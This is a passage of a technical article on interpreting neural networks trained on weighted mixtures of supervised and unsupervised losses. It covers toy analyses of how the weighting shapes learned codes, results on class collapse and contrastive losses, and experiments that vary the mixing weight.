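# Interpretability of models trained with mixed supervised and unsupervised objectives

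## What mixed training is and what there is to explain

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, to lower a loss. The loss measures how far the network's output is from a target. In supervised training the target comes from outside the input, such as a person's label for an image or an instrument's measurement. In unsupervised training the target comes from the input itself, as when a network has to rebuild an image from a compressed version of it. Many networks train on both kinds of loss at once, minimising a weighted sum of the two with shared weights. This complicates interpretability research, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes and how. A feature inside such a network may come from the labels, the raw data or some interaction of the two, and looking at the feature does not reveal which.

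### One network, two losses

About the plainest example is a network that Rathjens and Wiskott (2024), in *Classification and Reconstruction Processes in Deep Predictive Coding Networks*, trained on small standard image sets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An encoder turns an image x into a vector of numbers z, the representation or code. A classification head predicts the digit from z, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the same z. The encoder minimises

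L = (1 − λ)·L_lab + λ·L_unl

where L_lab, the labelled loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the correct class, and L_unl, the unlabelled loss, is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the original and those of the rebuilt image. The mixing weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the encoder and head form an ordinary classifier. At 1 the encoder and decoder form an ordinary autoencoder, a network that learns only to reproduce its input.

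Take one training step on an image of a 7. The encoder computes z. The head gives "7" a probability of 0.6, so the labelled loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51; the decoder produces a blurred 7 with some pixel error. Backpropagation then works out the gradient, which is how much each loss would change if a given weight rose slightly. The head's weights affect only the labelled loss and the decoder's only the unlabelled one. The encoder's weights affect both, because both losses depend on z, and at z the two gradients add:

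∂L/∂z = (1 − λ)·∂L_lab/∂z + λ·∂L_unl/∂z

The chain rule converts this sum into a gradient for each encoder weight, and each weight changes by a small step against its gradient. The updated weight doesn't show how much each loss contributed.

The value of λ also does not determine by itself how much each loss contributes to the gradient. Suppose λ is 0.9 and, for one coordinate of z, the labelled gradient is −2.0 and the reconstruction gradient is +0.1. The weighted sum is 0.1 × (−2.0) + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.11, so the labelled loss determines the direction of the step despite having only a tenth of the nominal weight. Summing the squared errors over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, instead of averaging them, also makes the reconstruction gradient 784 times larger at the same λ. Two values of λ can therefore be compared within one set-up, but the same value in two papers may stand for quite different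 mixtures.

Papers also write the weights differently. A loss of the form L_lab + w·L_unl has its minimum at the same parameters as the formula above with λ = w/(1 + w). *Supervised autoencoders*, by Le, Patterson and White, adds the two losses without weighting them, so λ is 0.5. The paper's name for an autoencoder with a labelled loss on its code, "supervised autoencoder", is still used. Every training example in the paper had a label, so mixed training does not require unlabelled examples. Le and colleagues argue that the reconstruction loss helps to select among the many encoders that fit the labels about equally well. In semi-supervised training, where only some examples have labels, the labelled loss applies to those examples and the unlabelled loss usually applies to all examples.

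### Losses that need no labels

Reconstruction is one of several ways to make a target without a label. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, describe each by what the encoder receives, what it has to predict and how the loss scores the prediction. For reconstruction the input is also the target, and with f for the encoder and g for the decoder the loss is

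‖x − g(f(x))‖²

In the denoising variant, the encoder receives a corrupted input and the decoder must reconstruct the clean one. In masked prediction, the encoder receives only part of the input, and the loss measures how well the model predicts the hidden part.

A consistency loss penalises a classifier for changing its prediction when someone alters the image in ways that should not matter, such as flipping or shifting it. If a(u) and a′(u) are two randomly altered copies of an unlabelled image u, and p is the predicted distribution over classes, the loss is

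‖p(y | a(u)) − p(y | a′(u))‖²

Pseudo-labelling turns the model's own confident predictions into targets. If the largest class probability reaches a threshold τ, the predicted class serves as the label and the usual classification loss applies; otherwise the image contributes nothing. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combines pseudo-labelling with consistency training by taking the pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image and training the model to give the same answer on a heavily distorted copy. It sets τ to 0.95, so a prediction of "cat" at 0.97 becomes a target but one at 0.80 does not. It adds the unlabelled loss to the labelled one with weight 1, so λ is 0.5 throughout training. The unlabelled loss still gains influence as training proceeds, because few predictions pass the threshold early on.

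Contrastive learning works on the code, or on a projection of it, instead of the class prediction. The encoder receives two altered copies of one image, with projected codes h and h⁺, and the loss is low when h is more similar to h⁺ than to the codes h⁻ of other images:

−log ( exp(s(h, h⁺)/T) / ( exp(s(h, h⁺)/T) + Σ exp(s(h, h⁻)/T) ) )

Here s is a similarity score, and T is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near codes from far ones. Non-contrastive methods only bring the codes of the two copies together, so they need another mechanism to stop the encoder from giving every image the same code (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025, *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*).

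Language models mostly use next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The loss is −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which penalizes the model for giving low probability to the token that actually follows.

Reconstruction and contrastive losses reach the encoder without passing through the classification head, so they can shape the code even if the head has learned nothing. Pseudo-label and consistency losses pass through the head. A pseudo-label also reflects what the model has already learned from the labelled examples, including any mistakes, so labels can influence the training target even when the example itself is unlabelled.

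### Joint and staged training

Joint training adds the supervised and unsupervised losses at every step. Staged training, which is older and still very common, first trains an encoder without labels, then trains a classifier on its codes, with the encoder either frozen or adjusted as well. Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014) built one model of each kind in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*. Their staged model, M1, learns to generate images from a short code, and a separate classifier is then trained on the codes. Their joint model, M2, treats the class as one of two hidden causes of the image, alongside a continuous code for everything else, and averages over the possible classes when the label is missing. In M2's basic objective, the part that predicts classes received a gradient only from unlabelled images. Kingma and colleagues thought this undesirable in a model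 they meant to use as a classifier, so they added a weighted classification loss on the labelled images. They also trained M2 on the codes of M1, so a single system can be staged in one part and joint in another.

Esser and colleagues constructed a small example from points on two intersecting discs in three-dimensional space, one disc per class, with 15 labelled points and up to 1,000 unlabelled ones. They learned two-dimensional codes from the unlabelled points, then trained a linear classifier on the codes of the labelled points. Codes from kernel principal component analysis, a classical method that looks for directions of large variation, helped the classifier little. Codes from VICReg, a non-contrastive method, almost separated the classes. One version of VICReg made altered copies by rotating each point within its own disc, which uses class information, and Esser and colleagues call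 this version hypothetical. Another version, which blanked out coordinates at random, also came close to separating the classes.

The focus here is joint training, with staged training as a comparison. In a staged model with a frozen encoder, every feature of the code comes from the unlabelled loss, because no labelled gradient reaches the encoder. If the second stage also adjusts the encoder, a researcher can still compare its internals before and after that stage, a method called model diffing. Joint training doesn't allow this comparison, because both losses train the network from the start.

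### From hybrid models to semi-supervised networks

The idea of mixing comes from statistics. A discriminative model learns only p(c | x), the probability of a class c given an input x. A generative model learns p(x, c), how inputs and classes occur together, and can therefore use inputs without labels. Discriminative models usually classify better when labels are plentiful, and in the early 2000s several groups looked for a combination. Raina, Shen and colleagues (2003), in *Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models*, fitted most of a model's parameters generatively and a small remaining set discriminatively. Others fitted all the parameters to a weighted sum of the two criteria, which Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, write as

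α·ln L_D + (1 − α)·ln L_G

with L_D the discriminative likelihood and L_G the generative one. The sum resembles the mixed objective above, but L_G contains the labels as well. Since ln p(x, c) = ln p(c | x) + ln p(x), the expression comes to ln p(c | x) + (1 − α)·ln p(x), leaving aside any prior on the parameters. In the convention used here λ is then (1 − α)/(2 − α), and the "purely generative" end, α = 0, sits at λ = 0.5. It is an even mixture.

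Bishop and Lasserre disliked the weighted sum because it does not maximise the likelihood of any well-defined model. They proposed keeping two copies of the parameters, one for predicting classes and one for modelling inputs, with a prior that ties the copies together loosely or tightly. In their demonstration, each of two classes has 200 points in a horizontally stretched cloud, only two points per class have labels, and the model wrongly assumes that the clouds are round. With the copies tied tightly, the model's boundary was at right angles to the correct one. With the copies independent, the 396 unlabelled points had no effect on the boundary. Accuracy was highest when the tie was between these extremes. Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, had already reported an intermediate optimum when labels are scarce. The gain from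 loosening the tie depends on the model's assumption about the data being wrong. If the clouds had been round, loosening the tie would only have reduced accuracy.

Researchers used the weighted sum to train neural networks anyway. In *Classification using Discriminative Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Larochelle and Bengio (2008) used a network with one hidden layer that models images and labels together, and compared four ways of training it on MNIST. Test error was 3.39% with generative training, 1.81% with discriminative training, 1.41% with generative training followed by supervised training of a classifier, and 1.28% with the weighted sum. They count differences of 0.2 percentage points as statistically significant on this test, so the weighted sum was better than discriminative training but not clearly better than generative training followed by supervised training. The weight that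 worked was also very small, since their α of 0.01 converts to a λ of about 0.01.

Later, Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks*, trained a deep classifier together with a decoder that removes noise at every layer, without a separate pretraining stage. In an early statement of the trade-off between the two losses, they explain that they gave the decoder direct connections to the lower layers of the encoder because pixel detail would otherwise take up room in the higher layers that classification could use better. They trace the use of an auxiliary task to Suddarth and Kergosien (1990), and cite Ranzato and Szummer (2008) for reconstruction at every level.

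### What there is to explain

Larochelle and Bengio's analysis of their hybrid shows that "explain" can cover several questions. They had also trained it to sort messages by newsgroup. For each newsgroup, they took the 20 hidden units with the largest weights towards it, added up those units' input weights and listed the words with the largest totals. The list roughly explains the label prediction by showing which words push the network towards that newsgroup. They also found that related newsgroups, such as those about computers, shared hidden units, which is a fact about the representation. Inspecting this one trained network cannot settle whether the labels or the modelling of word patterns produced the sharing, which is a question about the origin of a feature.

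An explanation of the label prediction can miss most of the representation. Suppose one coordinate of the code in Rathjens and Wiskott's network tracks the thickness of the pen stroke, and the decoder uses it but the head gives it a weight of zero. A correct account of why the network classified an image as a "7" will omit that coordinate. The explanation can also mislead about where features came from. In this design the head trains on its own loss at full strength whatever the value of λ, so at λ = 1 it still learns to classify, using a code that no label has shaped. An analysis of its predictions will then identify features that the head uses but that the labelled loss did not create.

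The natural way to find where a feature came from is to retrain the same architecture at several values of λ and see at which values the feature appears. Each run has to be repeated, because random initial weights alone will change the code. Rathjens and Wiskott trained every configuration five to ten times at each of twelve values of λ, about 10,000 networks in all. Even then, a feature may not be attributable to a single loss, because either loss alone might be enough to produce it, or it might appear only when both are present.

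### Probes, attribution, concepts and similarity

A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that researchers train on frozen codes to predict a property such as the digit's class, stroke thickness or angle. If it succeeds on new examples, the codes contain that property in a form the probe can extract, though the network may not use it. A powerful probe may also do much of the computing itself, so probe scores need a baseline. As a baseline, Rathjens and Wiskott trained classifiers and decoders on random projections of the images. In their models, the decoder's loss does not shape the encoder at λ = 0, so the decoder is in effect a probe. The same is true of the head at λ = 1.

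Attribution divides an output among its inputs. For a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the contribution of each input is its term in the sum. For a deep network, researchers approximate the contributions, for example by taking the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel or by covering part of the image and measuring how far the score falls. Other methods attribute an output to training examples instead of pixels. Both kinds of method need a single number to divide up, such as a class score. A code with hundreds of coordinates does not provide one, so label-free attribution has to construct a substitute.

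Concept-based analysis works with properties that people can name. In a common version, a researcher collects images with and without stripes and fits a linear boundary between their codes. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents "striped", and the researcher measures how much a class score changes when the code moves in that direction. This method can find only concepts that someone has collected examples of. A sparse autoencoder instead splits a trained network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and people name the features afterwards. It is a different method from the supervised autoencoder, though both are abbreviated "SAE".

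Similarity measures compare whole representations, which is what a comparison across values of λ requires. Matching coordinate to coordinate fails, since two networks can hold the same information with the coordinates permuted or rotated. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gets round this by comparing which inputs lie near each other in each code. In its linear form, with the codes of the same n inputs as the rows of matrices A and B and each column shifted to mean zero, it is

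CKA(A, B) = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖·‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value lies between 0 and 1 and does not change if either code is rotated or uniformly rescaled. Directions in which the codes vary most dominate it. Two encoders can therefore score close to 1 and still differ in a direction of small variance, which may be the one that carries the class.

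## Why the two losses can want different representations

A labelled loss depends on the code only through the predicted label, so dropping input details that do not help predict the label does not increase the loss. Reconstruction error penalises every omission. If the code leaves out a detail that is independent of everything else, the decoder's best guess is the detail's average value, and the expected squared error is its variance. In a photograph of a cat or dog, lighting changes almost every pixel but gives little indication of which animal it is, while the shape of the ears affects few pixels but helps a great deal in telling the two apart. Li and colleagues state the general principle that the target of a loss determines what information the code has to preserve.

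### A code with room for one number

Suppose that each input has two independent coordinates with mean zero. One is a nuisance, n, with variance 4. The other, y, has variance 1 and is also the label. The code is a single number,

z = a·n + b·y, with a² + b² = 1

and both the head and the decoder are linear and as good as the code allows. The share of the label's variance that the code explains is

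t = b² / (4a² + b²)

The share t is 1 if the code z is y alone and 0 if it is the nuisance n alone. An even blend, with a² = b² = ½, gives t = 0.2, because n varies more than y and dominates z.

The head's squared error is the label variance that the code fails to explain, 1 − t. The decoder makes the same error on y. It also has to rebuild n, of which the code explains a share 1 − t, leaving an error of 4t. The reconstruction error is therefore (1 − t) + 4t = 1 + 3t, and the total is

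L = (1 − λ)(1 − t) + λ(1 + 3t) = 1 + (4λ − 1)·t

The total loss is linear in t, so its minimum lies at one end. When λ is below 1/4, the slope is negative and the best code is the label coordinate alone. The best code switches to the nuisance alone when λ is above 1/4. At exactly 1/4, every code gives the same total. A blend is never better than both extremes. In general, the switch comes at λ = v/s², where v is the variance of the label and s² is the variance of the nuisance. If the label has variance 1 and the nuisance has variance 100, the nuisance replaces the label once λ exceeds 0.01.

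Past the switch, the model learns the same code that reconstruction alone would produce. Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018), in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning*, note that a linear autoencoder whose code has fewer dimensions than its input corresponds to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of largest variance.

At λ = 0.2, a linear probe for the label explains all of the label's variance and one for the nuisance explains none, but at λ = 0.3 the results are reversed. A researcher who trained only the λ = 0.3 model would find no trace of the label, even though the supervised loss had 70% of the nominal weight. That model's head would output zero for every input, so an attribution method would have nothing to attribute.

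With a two-number code, the encoder can keep both coordinates, so both errors are zero for every λ strictly between 0 and 1 and the conflict disappears. For longer inputs, the best code of k numbers keeps the k coordinates that lower the total loss most. Keeping the label coordinate lowers it by (1 − λ)v + λv = v, whatever the value of λ, because y counts in both losses. Keeping a nuisance coordinate with variance s² lowers it by λs². With nuisance variances of 100, 25 and 4 and a label variance of 1, a one-number code drops the label once λ exceeds 0.01, a two-number code once it exceeds 0.04, and a three-number code once it exceeds 0.25, while a four-number code always keeps it. Deep networks probably switch less sharply, since a nonlinear encoder can squeeze several details into one number and training may stop short of the minimum.

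### What the stability bound guarantees

Le and colleagues proved that linear supervised autoencoders are uniformly stable. Replacing one of the N training examples and retraining the model changes the labelled loss on a new input, with high probability, by at most an amount proportional to 1/N. A stable algorithm makes similar errors on training data and on new data. The theorem limits only the gap between these errors, so it does not necessarily rule out the failures described above. A penalty on weight size gives a bound of the same order, but Le and colleagues prefer reconstruction because the penalty shrinks all weights indiscriminately.

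The proof assumes that inputs, labels and weights are bounded and that the reconstruction loss is strongly convex, as squared error is. It also assumes that a linear combination of a small set of training inputs can closely approximate any new input, and that changing the encoder affects reconstruction errors on this set roughly as it does on the rest of the data. Finally, it assumes that if two encoders lead to different label losses on an input, the decoder produces different reconstructions from their codes. Reconstruction can stabilize the encoder only if changes to the code that affect the head's output also affect the decoder's.

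None of this requires the code to contain the label. In the one-number example, the λ of 0.5 that Le and colleagues use is well past the point where the nuisance becomes the best code. The model is very stable, because replacing one training example in thousands barely changes this code. But its label error is as large as if it had ignored the input, on both training and new data.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Le and colleagues' paper raised a similar objection, writing that the bound does not necessarily suggest better performance and that reconstruction losses have sometimes harmed performance. Some of the paper's own small networks did worse with reconstruction than without it. The reviewer also asked what would keep the encoder's weights bounded as the data grow if nothing penalises their size. The theorem covers a mixed objective, which few results in this area do, but it is about generalisation.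 Learning what the code contains would require something closer to an identifiability guarantee, like the one for the contrastive method xCEBRA, which gives conditions for recovering the factors behind the data.

### Labelled losses that collapse each class

In the example, the labelled loss allowed the encoder to drop the nuisance but did not require it. Some labelled losses reach their minimum only when the code has dropped everything except the class.

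The effect first became prominent in ordinary classifiers. Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020 that, late in training, the top-layer codes of training images from one class gather around the class mean, while the means of different classes move as far apart as they can. This is neural collapse. Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, measure it for two classes i and j with

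(Varᵢ + Varⱼ) / (2‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²)

where μ and Var are the mean and variance of a class's codes. If both variances are 1 and the means are 10 apart, the value is 2/200, or 0.01. Full collapse gives 0, and then no probe can recover anything about an image beyond its class. At 0.01 a probe still might, because it can magnify small differences. Neural collapse is a finding about purely supervised networks, so a mixed model need not show it.

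Supervised contrastive learning has a similar minimum. Its loss treats all images of a class as positives for one another, in addition to altered copies of the same image. Graf and colleagues (2021) showed that this loss is lowest when every class occupies a single point and the points are equally spaced, an arrangement called class collapse. The ordinary contrastive loss, which uses no labels, is lowest when all images are equally far apart, regardless of class.

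Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out what minimises a weighted sum of the two. Their weight on the unlabelled term is exactly λ. They consider m classes with n images each, codes of length 1 and at least mn − 1 dimensions. In the simplest case, with one copy of each image, every minimiser belongs to a family with a single parameter δ between 0 and 1. The similarity (cosine) of two images from the same class is

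1 − δ²·mn/(mn − 1)

and that of two images from different classes is

−1/(m − 1) + δ²·m(n − 1)/((m − 1)(mn − 1))

With two classes of two images each, the similarity at δ = 0 is 1 within a class and −1 between classes, which is class collapse. At δ = 0.5 the similarities are 0.67 and −0.83, and at δ = 1 both are −0.33, so the class no longer affects the distances.

Substituting these expressions into the loss shows how much unlabelled loss is needed to undo the collapse. For the four images, the collapsed code remains optimal until λ exceeds 1 − ½·tanh(1/T), where T is the temperature in the contrastive loss. With T = 0.5 this threshold is about 0.52, so a mixture with λ = 0.3 has exactly the same optimal code as the labelled loss alone. At λ = 0.75 the similarity within a class falls to about 0.53. The threshold depends heavily on the temperature and the number of images per class, so 0.52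 is no guide to real data, but a nonzero λ does not by itself guarantee that the unlabelled loss has changed the optimum.

The theorem assumes that codes can go anywhere, with no encoder to connect similar images. In the resulting family, all pairs of codes within a class are equally similar. If the class is "animal", the codes have spread out, but they don't reveal the subclasses, because a cat's code is no closer to those of other cats than to those of dogs.

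### Why spreading the codes is not enough

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) had already identified this problem in a related mixture in *Perfectly Balanced*. They combined the supervised contrastive loss with a term that rewards similarity between an image and its altered copy and penalises similarity between the image and others of its class. The term uses labels to choose the other images, so it is only partly an unlabelled loss, and its weight α does not correspond exactly to λ. For two classes and an encoder that can place any image anywhere, they proved that a partly spread code has a lower loss than either full collapse or a uniform spread over a range of α starting at 2/3. They did not find the code with the lowest loss, and Lee and colleagues point out that the analysis does not extend beyond three classes.

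With such an encoder, swapping the codes of any two animals leaves the loss unchanged, so an encoder that groups the cats can have the same loss as one that scatters them among the dogs. Chen and colleagues derived a bound on the error of a subclass classifier that scales with σ/s, where s is the average distance of a class's codes from the class mean and σ is the average distance of a subclass's codes from the subclass mean. Spreading out a class's codes raises s, but lowering σ requires grouping the codes of each subclass. Something other than the basic loss has to produce this grouping, and Chen and colleagues considered three candidates: an encoder constrained to give similar inputs similar codes, data augmentation, and an autoencoder that learns distinctions within each class. They found the constraint unrealistic for deep networks and relied on the other two.

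The researchers trained encoders on coarse labels, such as animal or vehicle for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They then froze the encoders and trained linear probes to predict the original classes. The autoencoder was a separate network, trained with a reconstruction loss and a classification loss, and they attached its code to the contrastive encoder's code. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

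| Losses used to train the code | CIFAR-10 (2 coarse classes) | CIFAR-100 (20 coarse classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 51.8 | 56.1 |
| Ordinary contrastive | 77.6 | 60.5 |
| Supervised and ordinary contrastive | 77.6 | 55.7 |
| Supervised contrastive and within-class spread | 77.1 | 58.7 |
| Supervised contrastive and autoencoder | 71.7 | 63.8 |
| Supervised contrastive, spread and autoencoder | 79.1 | 65.0 |

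All the contrastive encoders also had a classification head trained on the coarse labels, so even the ordinary contrastive one was a mixed model. Combining the supervised and ordinary contrastive losses raised accuracy by about 26 points on CIFAR-10 but not at all on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues think collapse is easier with fewer coarse classes, so spreading the codes matters more when there are fewer of them.

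The gains from the autoencoder are weaker evidence about mixed objectives, because attaching a second code enlarges the representation and the two networks do not have to share a representation. The gains also depended on labels. A class-conditional autoencoder improved supervised contrastive learning by 11.0 points on average and a generic one by 2.0, so reconstruction without labels recovered little of the lost detail.

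Collapse can also come from the training process. According to Lee and colleagues, Xue and colleagues showed in 2023 that the bias of gradient descent can merge subclasses and suppress the harder features of a class. Their analysis covers only the spectral contrastive loss, a variant practitioners rarely use.

### A theorem about shares of the code

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction*, describe the conflict between contrastive and reconstruction losses as a problem of allocation. They write a code of length 1 as

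Z = √α_D·z_D + √α_P·z_P + √α_N·z_N

with three perpendicular components: z_D separates categories, z_P carries fine perceptual detail and z_N is noise. The shares α_D, α_P and α_N add up to 1. Under further assumptions about how the losses depend on the shares, the theorem gives lower limits for the two losses,

L_con ≥ c₁ + κ_P·α_P + κ_N·α_N

L_rec ≥ c₂ + κ_D·(1 − α_P) + κ′_N·α_N

where every κ is a positive constant. Giving perceptual detail a larger share at the expense of categories raises the limit on the contrastive loss and lowers the limit on reconstruction.

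The formula for the contrastive loss uses labels to define positives as images of the same class, but the training uses no labels. Han and colleagues explain that they use the class only to formalise the aim, and that the actual positives are altered copies of one image. Their experiments therefore combine two unlabelled losses. Training with the formula as written would be a mixed objective in the sense used here, but they did not do this, so applying the theorem to labelled losses is an extrapolation.

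Much of the conflict also follows from the set-up. The shares compete because they must add up to 1 and no component of the code serves both purposes. The shares also measure the code's length, not its information. In the two-coordinate example, a two-number code could shrink the label to a hundredth of its original size with both errors still zero, because the linear readouts would scale it back up. Han and colleagues conclude that both losses cannot be reduced at once, but their inequalities imply this only when there is no noise left to remove. Otherwise, moving some of the noise share to the category component lowers both limits.

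### Three meanings of conflict

Han and colleagues trained CLIP, a widely used image encoder, on the sum of the two losses and found that the gradients at the code pointed in opposing directions in 86.3% of steps. They present this as confirmation of the conflict in the theorem. But opposed gradients mean only that, at that point in training, a small step that lowers one loss raises the other. They don't establish that the losses have different optima, meaning that no code minimises both, or that they compete for capacity, meaning that no code of the current size minimises both but a larger one would.

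The two losses can have opposing gradients even when they share an optimum. Suppose that, partway through training, one coordinate of a wide code is w·y with w = 0.5. The head multiplies it by 1 to predict the label y, and the decoder multiplies it by 3 to reconstruct an input coordinate that also equals y. The predicted label, 0.5y, is too small, so raising w would reduce the labelled loss. The reconstructed coordinate, 1.5y, is too large, so lowering w would reduce the reconstruction error. Both errors would be zero if w and the two multipliers were all 1, so the conflict comes from readouts that have not finished learning.

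The contrastive losses have different optima even when capacity is not limited. Lee and colleagues assume enough dimensions to place all images at equal distances from one another, yet the supervised loss is still lowest when each class is a single point, so adding dimensions would not change the result. The two losses can still agree for part of training. In the four-image example, δ above 1 means that images of the same class are further apart than images of different classes. If training starts there, both losses fall as δ shrinks towards 1. Their gradients oppose each other only when δ is below 1.

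Opposed gradients are also a normal result of convergence. At a minimum of the weighted sum, the two weighted gradients on the encoder's weights cancel, so either both are zero or they point in exactly opposite directions. Han and colleagues found that the gradients became opposed in almost every case late in training. Any two losses with slightly different optima could produce that pattern, so the frequency of opposition does not measure how far apart the optima are. The same caution applies to measurements of gradient alignment in pseudo-label training.

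Limited capacity does not always cause a conflict. If the nuisance variance in the one-number example falls from 4 to 0.5, the total loss becomes 1 + (0.5λ − 1)·t, which decreases as t increases for every λ from 0 to 1. The code still has room for only one coordinate, but both losses are lowest when it keeps the label.

### When the input's structure follows the classes

In that last case, the label's direction is the direction of largest variance, so training on reconstruction can find it without labels. Thousands of unlabelled inputs can determine the direction accurately, and a few labelled ones are then enough to fit the head. Tschannen and colleagues argue more generally that labelled examples are often too few to learn a good representation, so the unsupervised task helps to learn one that generalises, while the labels guide it towards what matters. Epstein and Meir (2019) prove a version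 of this claim in *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders*. Under their assumptions, an autoencoder that generalises well can improve any semi-supervised learning scheme.

Natural images seem to have some of this structure. Ben-Shaul and colleagues used VICReg, a non-contrastive method, to train a network on CIFAR-100 without labels. They then assigned each training image to the class with the nearest mean code, which was correct for about 41% of images, compared with 1% for random guessing. The codes also grouped images by broader categories, such as fish. A linear probe's accuracy on the classes kept improving after the network had learned to group the copies of each image. Ben-Shaul and colleagues attribute much of the class structure to the part of VICReg's loss that prevents the codes from all becoming the same.

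A labelled loss added to such a network would start from a code that already reflects the classes. At 41%, the code is far from collapse, so it also keeps other differences between images. The finding comes from a model trained without labels, but it affects how to interpret mixed ones. If a mixed model's code groups images by class, the grouping alone is not evidence that the labels produced it.

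Whether the losses help each other also depends on which loss is used for the unlabelled data. In the two-disc example from Esser and colleagues, a classifier trained on the 15 labelled points alone was about 70% accurate, and adding its own pseudo-labels for the unlabelled points did not improve its accuracy. Extra unlabelled points improved the representations from VICReg but not those from kernel principal component analysis.

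## Experiments that vary the weight between labels and reconstruction

For deep networks, nobody can work out the best code at each λ on paper, so researchers train many networks and compare them. Rathjens and Wiskott did this because designers of brain-inspired networks that classify and reconstruct images from the same layers had mostly assumed that each task would help the other. These networks are loosely modelled on predictive coding, a theory in which each visual area of the brain predicts the activity of the area before it. Rane and colleagues had reported a counterexample in 2020. When they added a classification head to PredNet, a network of this kind that predicts video frames, the predicted frames got worse, and the network still classified less accurately than comparable ordinary classifiers.

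To find out whether the problem was limited to PredNet, Rathjens and Wiskott built encoders, decoders and heads from fully connected layers, convolutional layers or vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each. They trained all three types on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small grey images of clothes, and also trained the convolutional and transformer networks on CIFAR-10. The twelve values of λ were spaced most closely near 0 and 1, and included 0.01, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.99.

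In almost every configuration, accuracy was highest at λ = 0, reconstruction was best at λ = 1, and neither task benefited from the other at any value in between. Reconstruction got worse fairly evenly as λ fell, while accuracy dropped sharply only when λ was close to 1. Rathjens and Wiskott therefore consider 0.9 a workable balance. Convolutional networks lost a lot of reconstruction quality near λ = 0, while transformers lost accuracy abruptly near λ = 1.

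Part of the asymmetry may come from the different scales of the two losses. A classification head that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a labelled loss of ln 10, about 2.3, whereas the squared error averaged over pixels is usually much smaller. If the squared error were 0.1, the two weighted losses would be equal at about λ = 0.96. This is only a rough guide because loss values are not gradients, but it suggests that training at λ = 0.9 may still be mostly supervised in this set-up.

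### What the codes looked like

Rathjens and Wiskott also trained fully connected networks with codes of only three numbers, which they could plot directly. At λ = 0, each class formed a nearly straight ray from a common centre, and the rays pointed in directions as different as possible. At λ = 0.2, the rays were still visible, but the points scattered more around each one. At λ = 1, the classes formed partly overlapping clouds instead of rays.

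A ray is less extreme than the single point per class that complete neural collapse would produce. With a linear head, moving a code outwards along its ray scales up the class scores, so the code's direction can give the class and its distance along the ray can give the confidence. Such a code can hold little else about the image, which is consistent with the reconstructions. At λ = 0, where the decoder is in effect a probe, it produced much the same prototype for every image of a class. It recovered some details of individual images at λ = 0.2 and many more at λ = 1.

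These plots are the study's closest evidence on interpretability. They show one example network for each λ, compared by eye. For the other networks, Rathjens and Wiskott measured accuracy and pixel error, which do not show whether single coordinates have recognisable meanings or whether attributions become easier to follow as λ changes.

### Larger codes and larger networks

If the losses compete for room in the code, a larger code should reduce the trade-off. Rathjens and Wiskott varied the code size of the fully connected networks from 3 to 512 numbers. At λ = 0, accuracy was at or near its maximum with four numbers. Networks with λ between 0 and 1 needed more, but beyond some size they matched or nearly matched the accuracy of the λ = 0 networks. Reconstruction kept improving with code size at every λ. They conclude that class information takes up little space and visual detail takes up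 a lot, so a mixture that favours reconstruction can do well at both classification and reconstruction once the code is large enough. The conflict in the two-coordinate example also disappears when the code has room for both numbers.

At λ = 1 the gap in accuracy stayed much wider, even in large codes, so limited code size can't be the whole reason. When the decoder can rebuild a 7 that a person would recognise, the code must contain the class, but apparently in a form that is hard for a small head to extract. Adding a little labelled loss to the encoder's training changes that form, and the λ = 0.99 networks did not have this problem once their codes were large.

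Network size also affected accuracy when the code was fixed at 16 numbers. The smallest networks, with one layer each in the encoder, decoder and head, lost substantial accuracy on MNIST once λ reached about 0.6. The largest, with four layers in the encoder and decoder and two in the head, lost a little accuracy only near λ = 1. "Capacity" here therefore has to include the network's ability to pack information into the code and unpack it, as well as the code's length. The experiments do not fully separate the effects of code length and network size, because a longer code also adds weights to the layers on either side of it.

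Some of the results look more like failures of training than limits of capacity. Large codes from principal component analysis often gave reconstructions as good as those at λ = 1, or better. An encoder trained only to reconstruct should at least match them if training finds the best solution. In the smallest MNIST networks, reconstruction got worse as λ approached 1. With six-number codes, the decoder produced a blurred average of each digit at λ = 0 but a single blurred average of all the digits at λ = 1. Rathjens and Wiskott suggest that digit labels carry unusually much information about the pixels, and treat the case as an outlier. But the encoder at λ = 1 could have produced the same code as the one trained on labels, which would have given a lower reconstruction error. Training did not find that code without the labels, so they helped the network to reconstruct in this case.

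### How much label information the large variations carry

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, examined what a reconstruction loss gives priority to. They used principal component analysis to order the directions in which a set of images varies, from most pixel variance to least. They then removed some of the directions from every image and trained an ordinary classifier on what was left. On TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the top directions that explain 90% of the pixel variance gave a test accuracy of 45%. The bottom directions, with only 20% of the variance, gave 55%. (The two sets overlap slightly, which is why the percentages exceed 100.)

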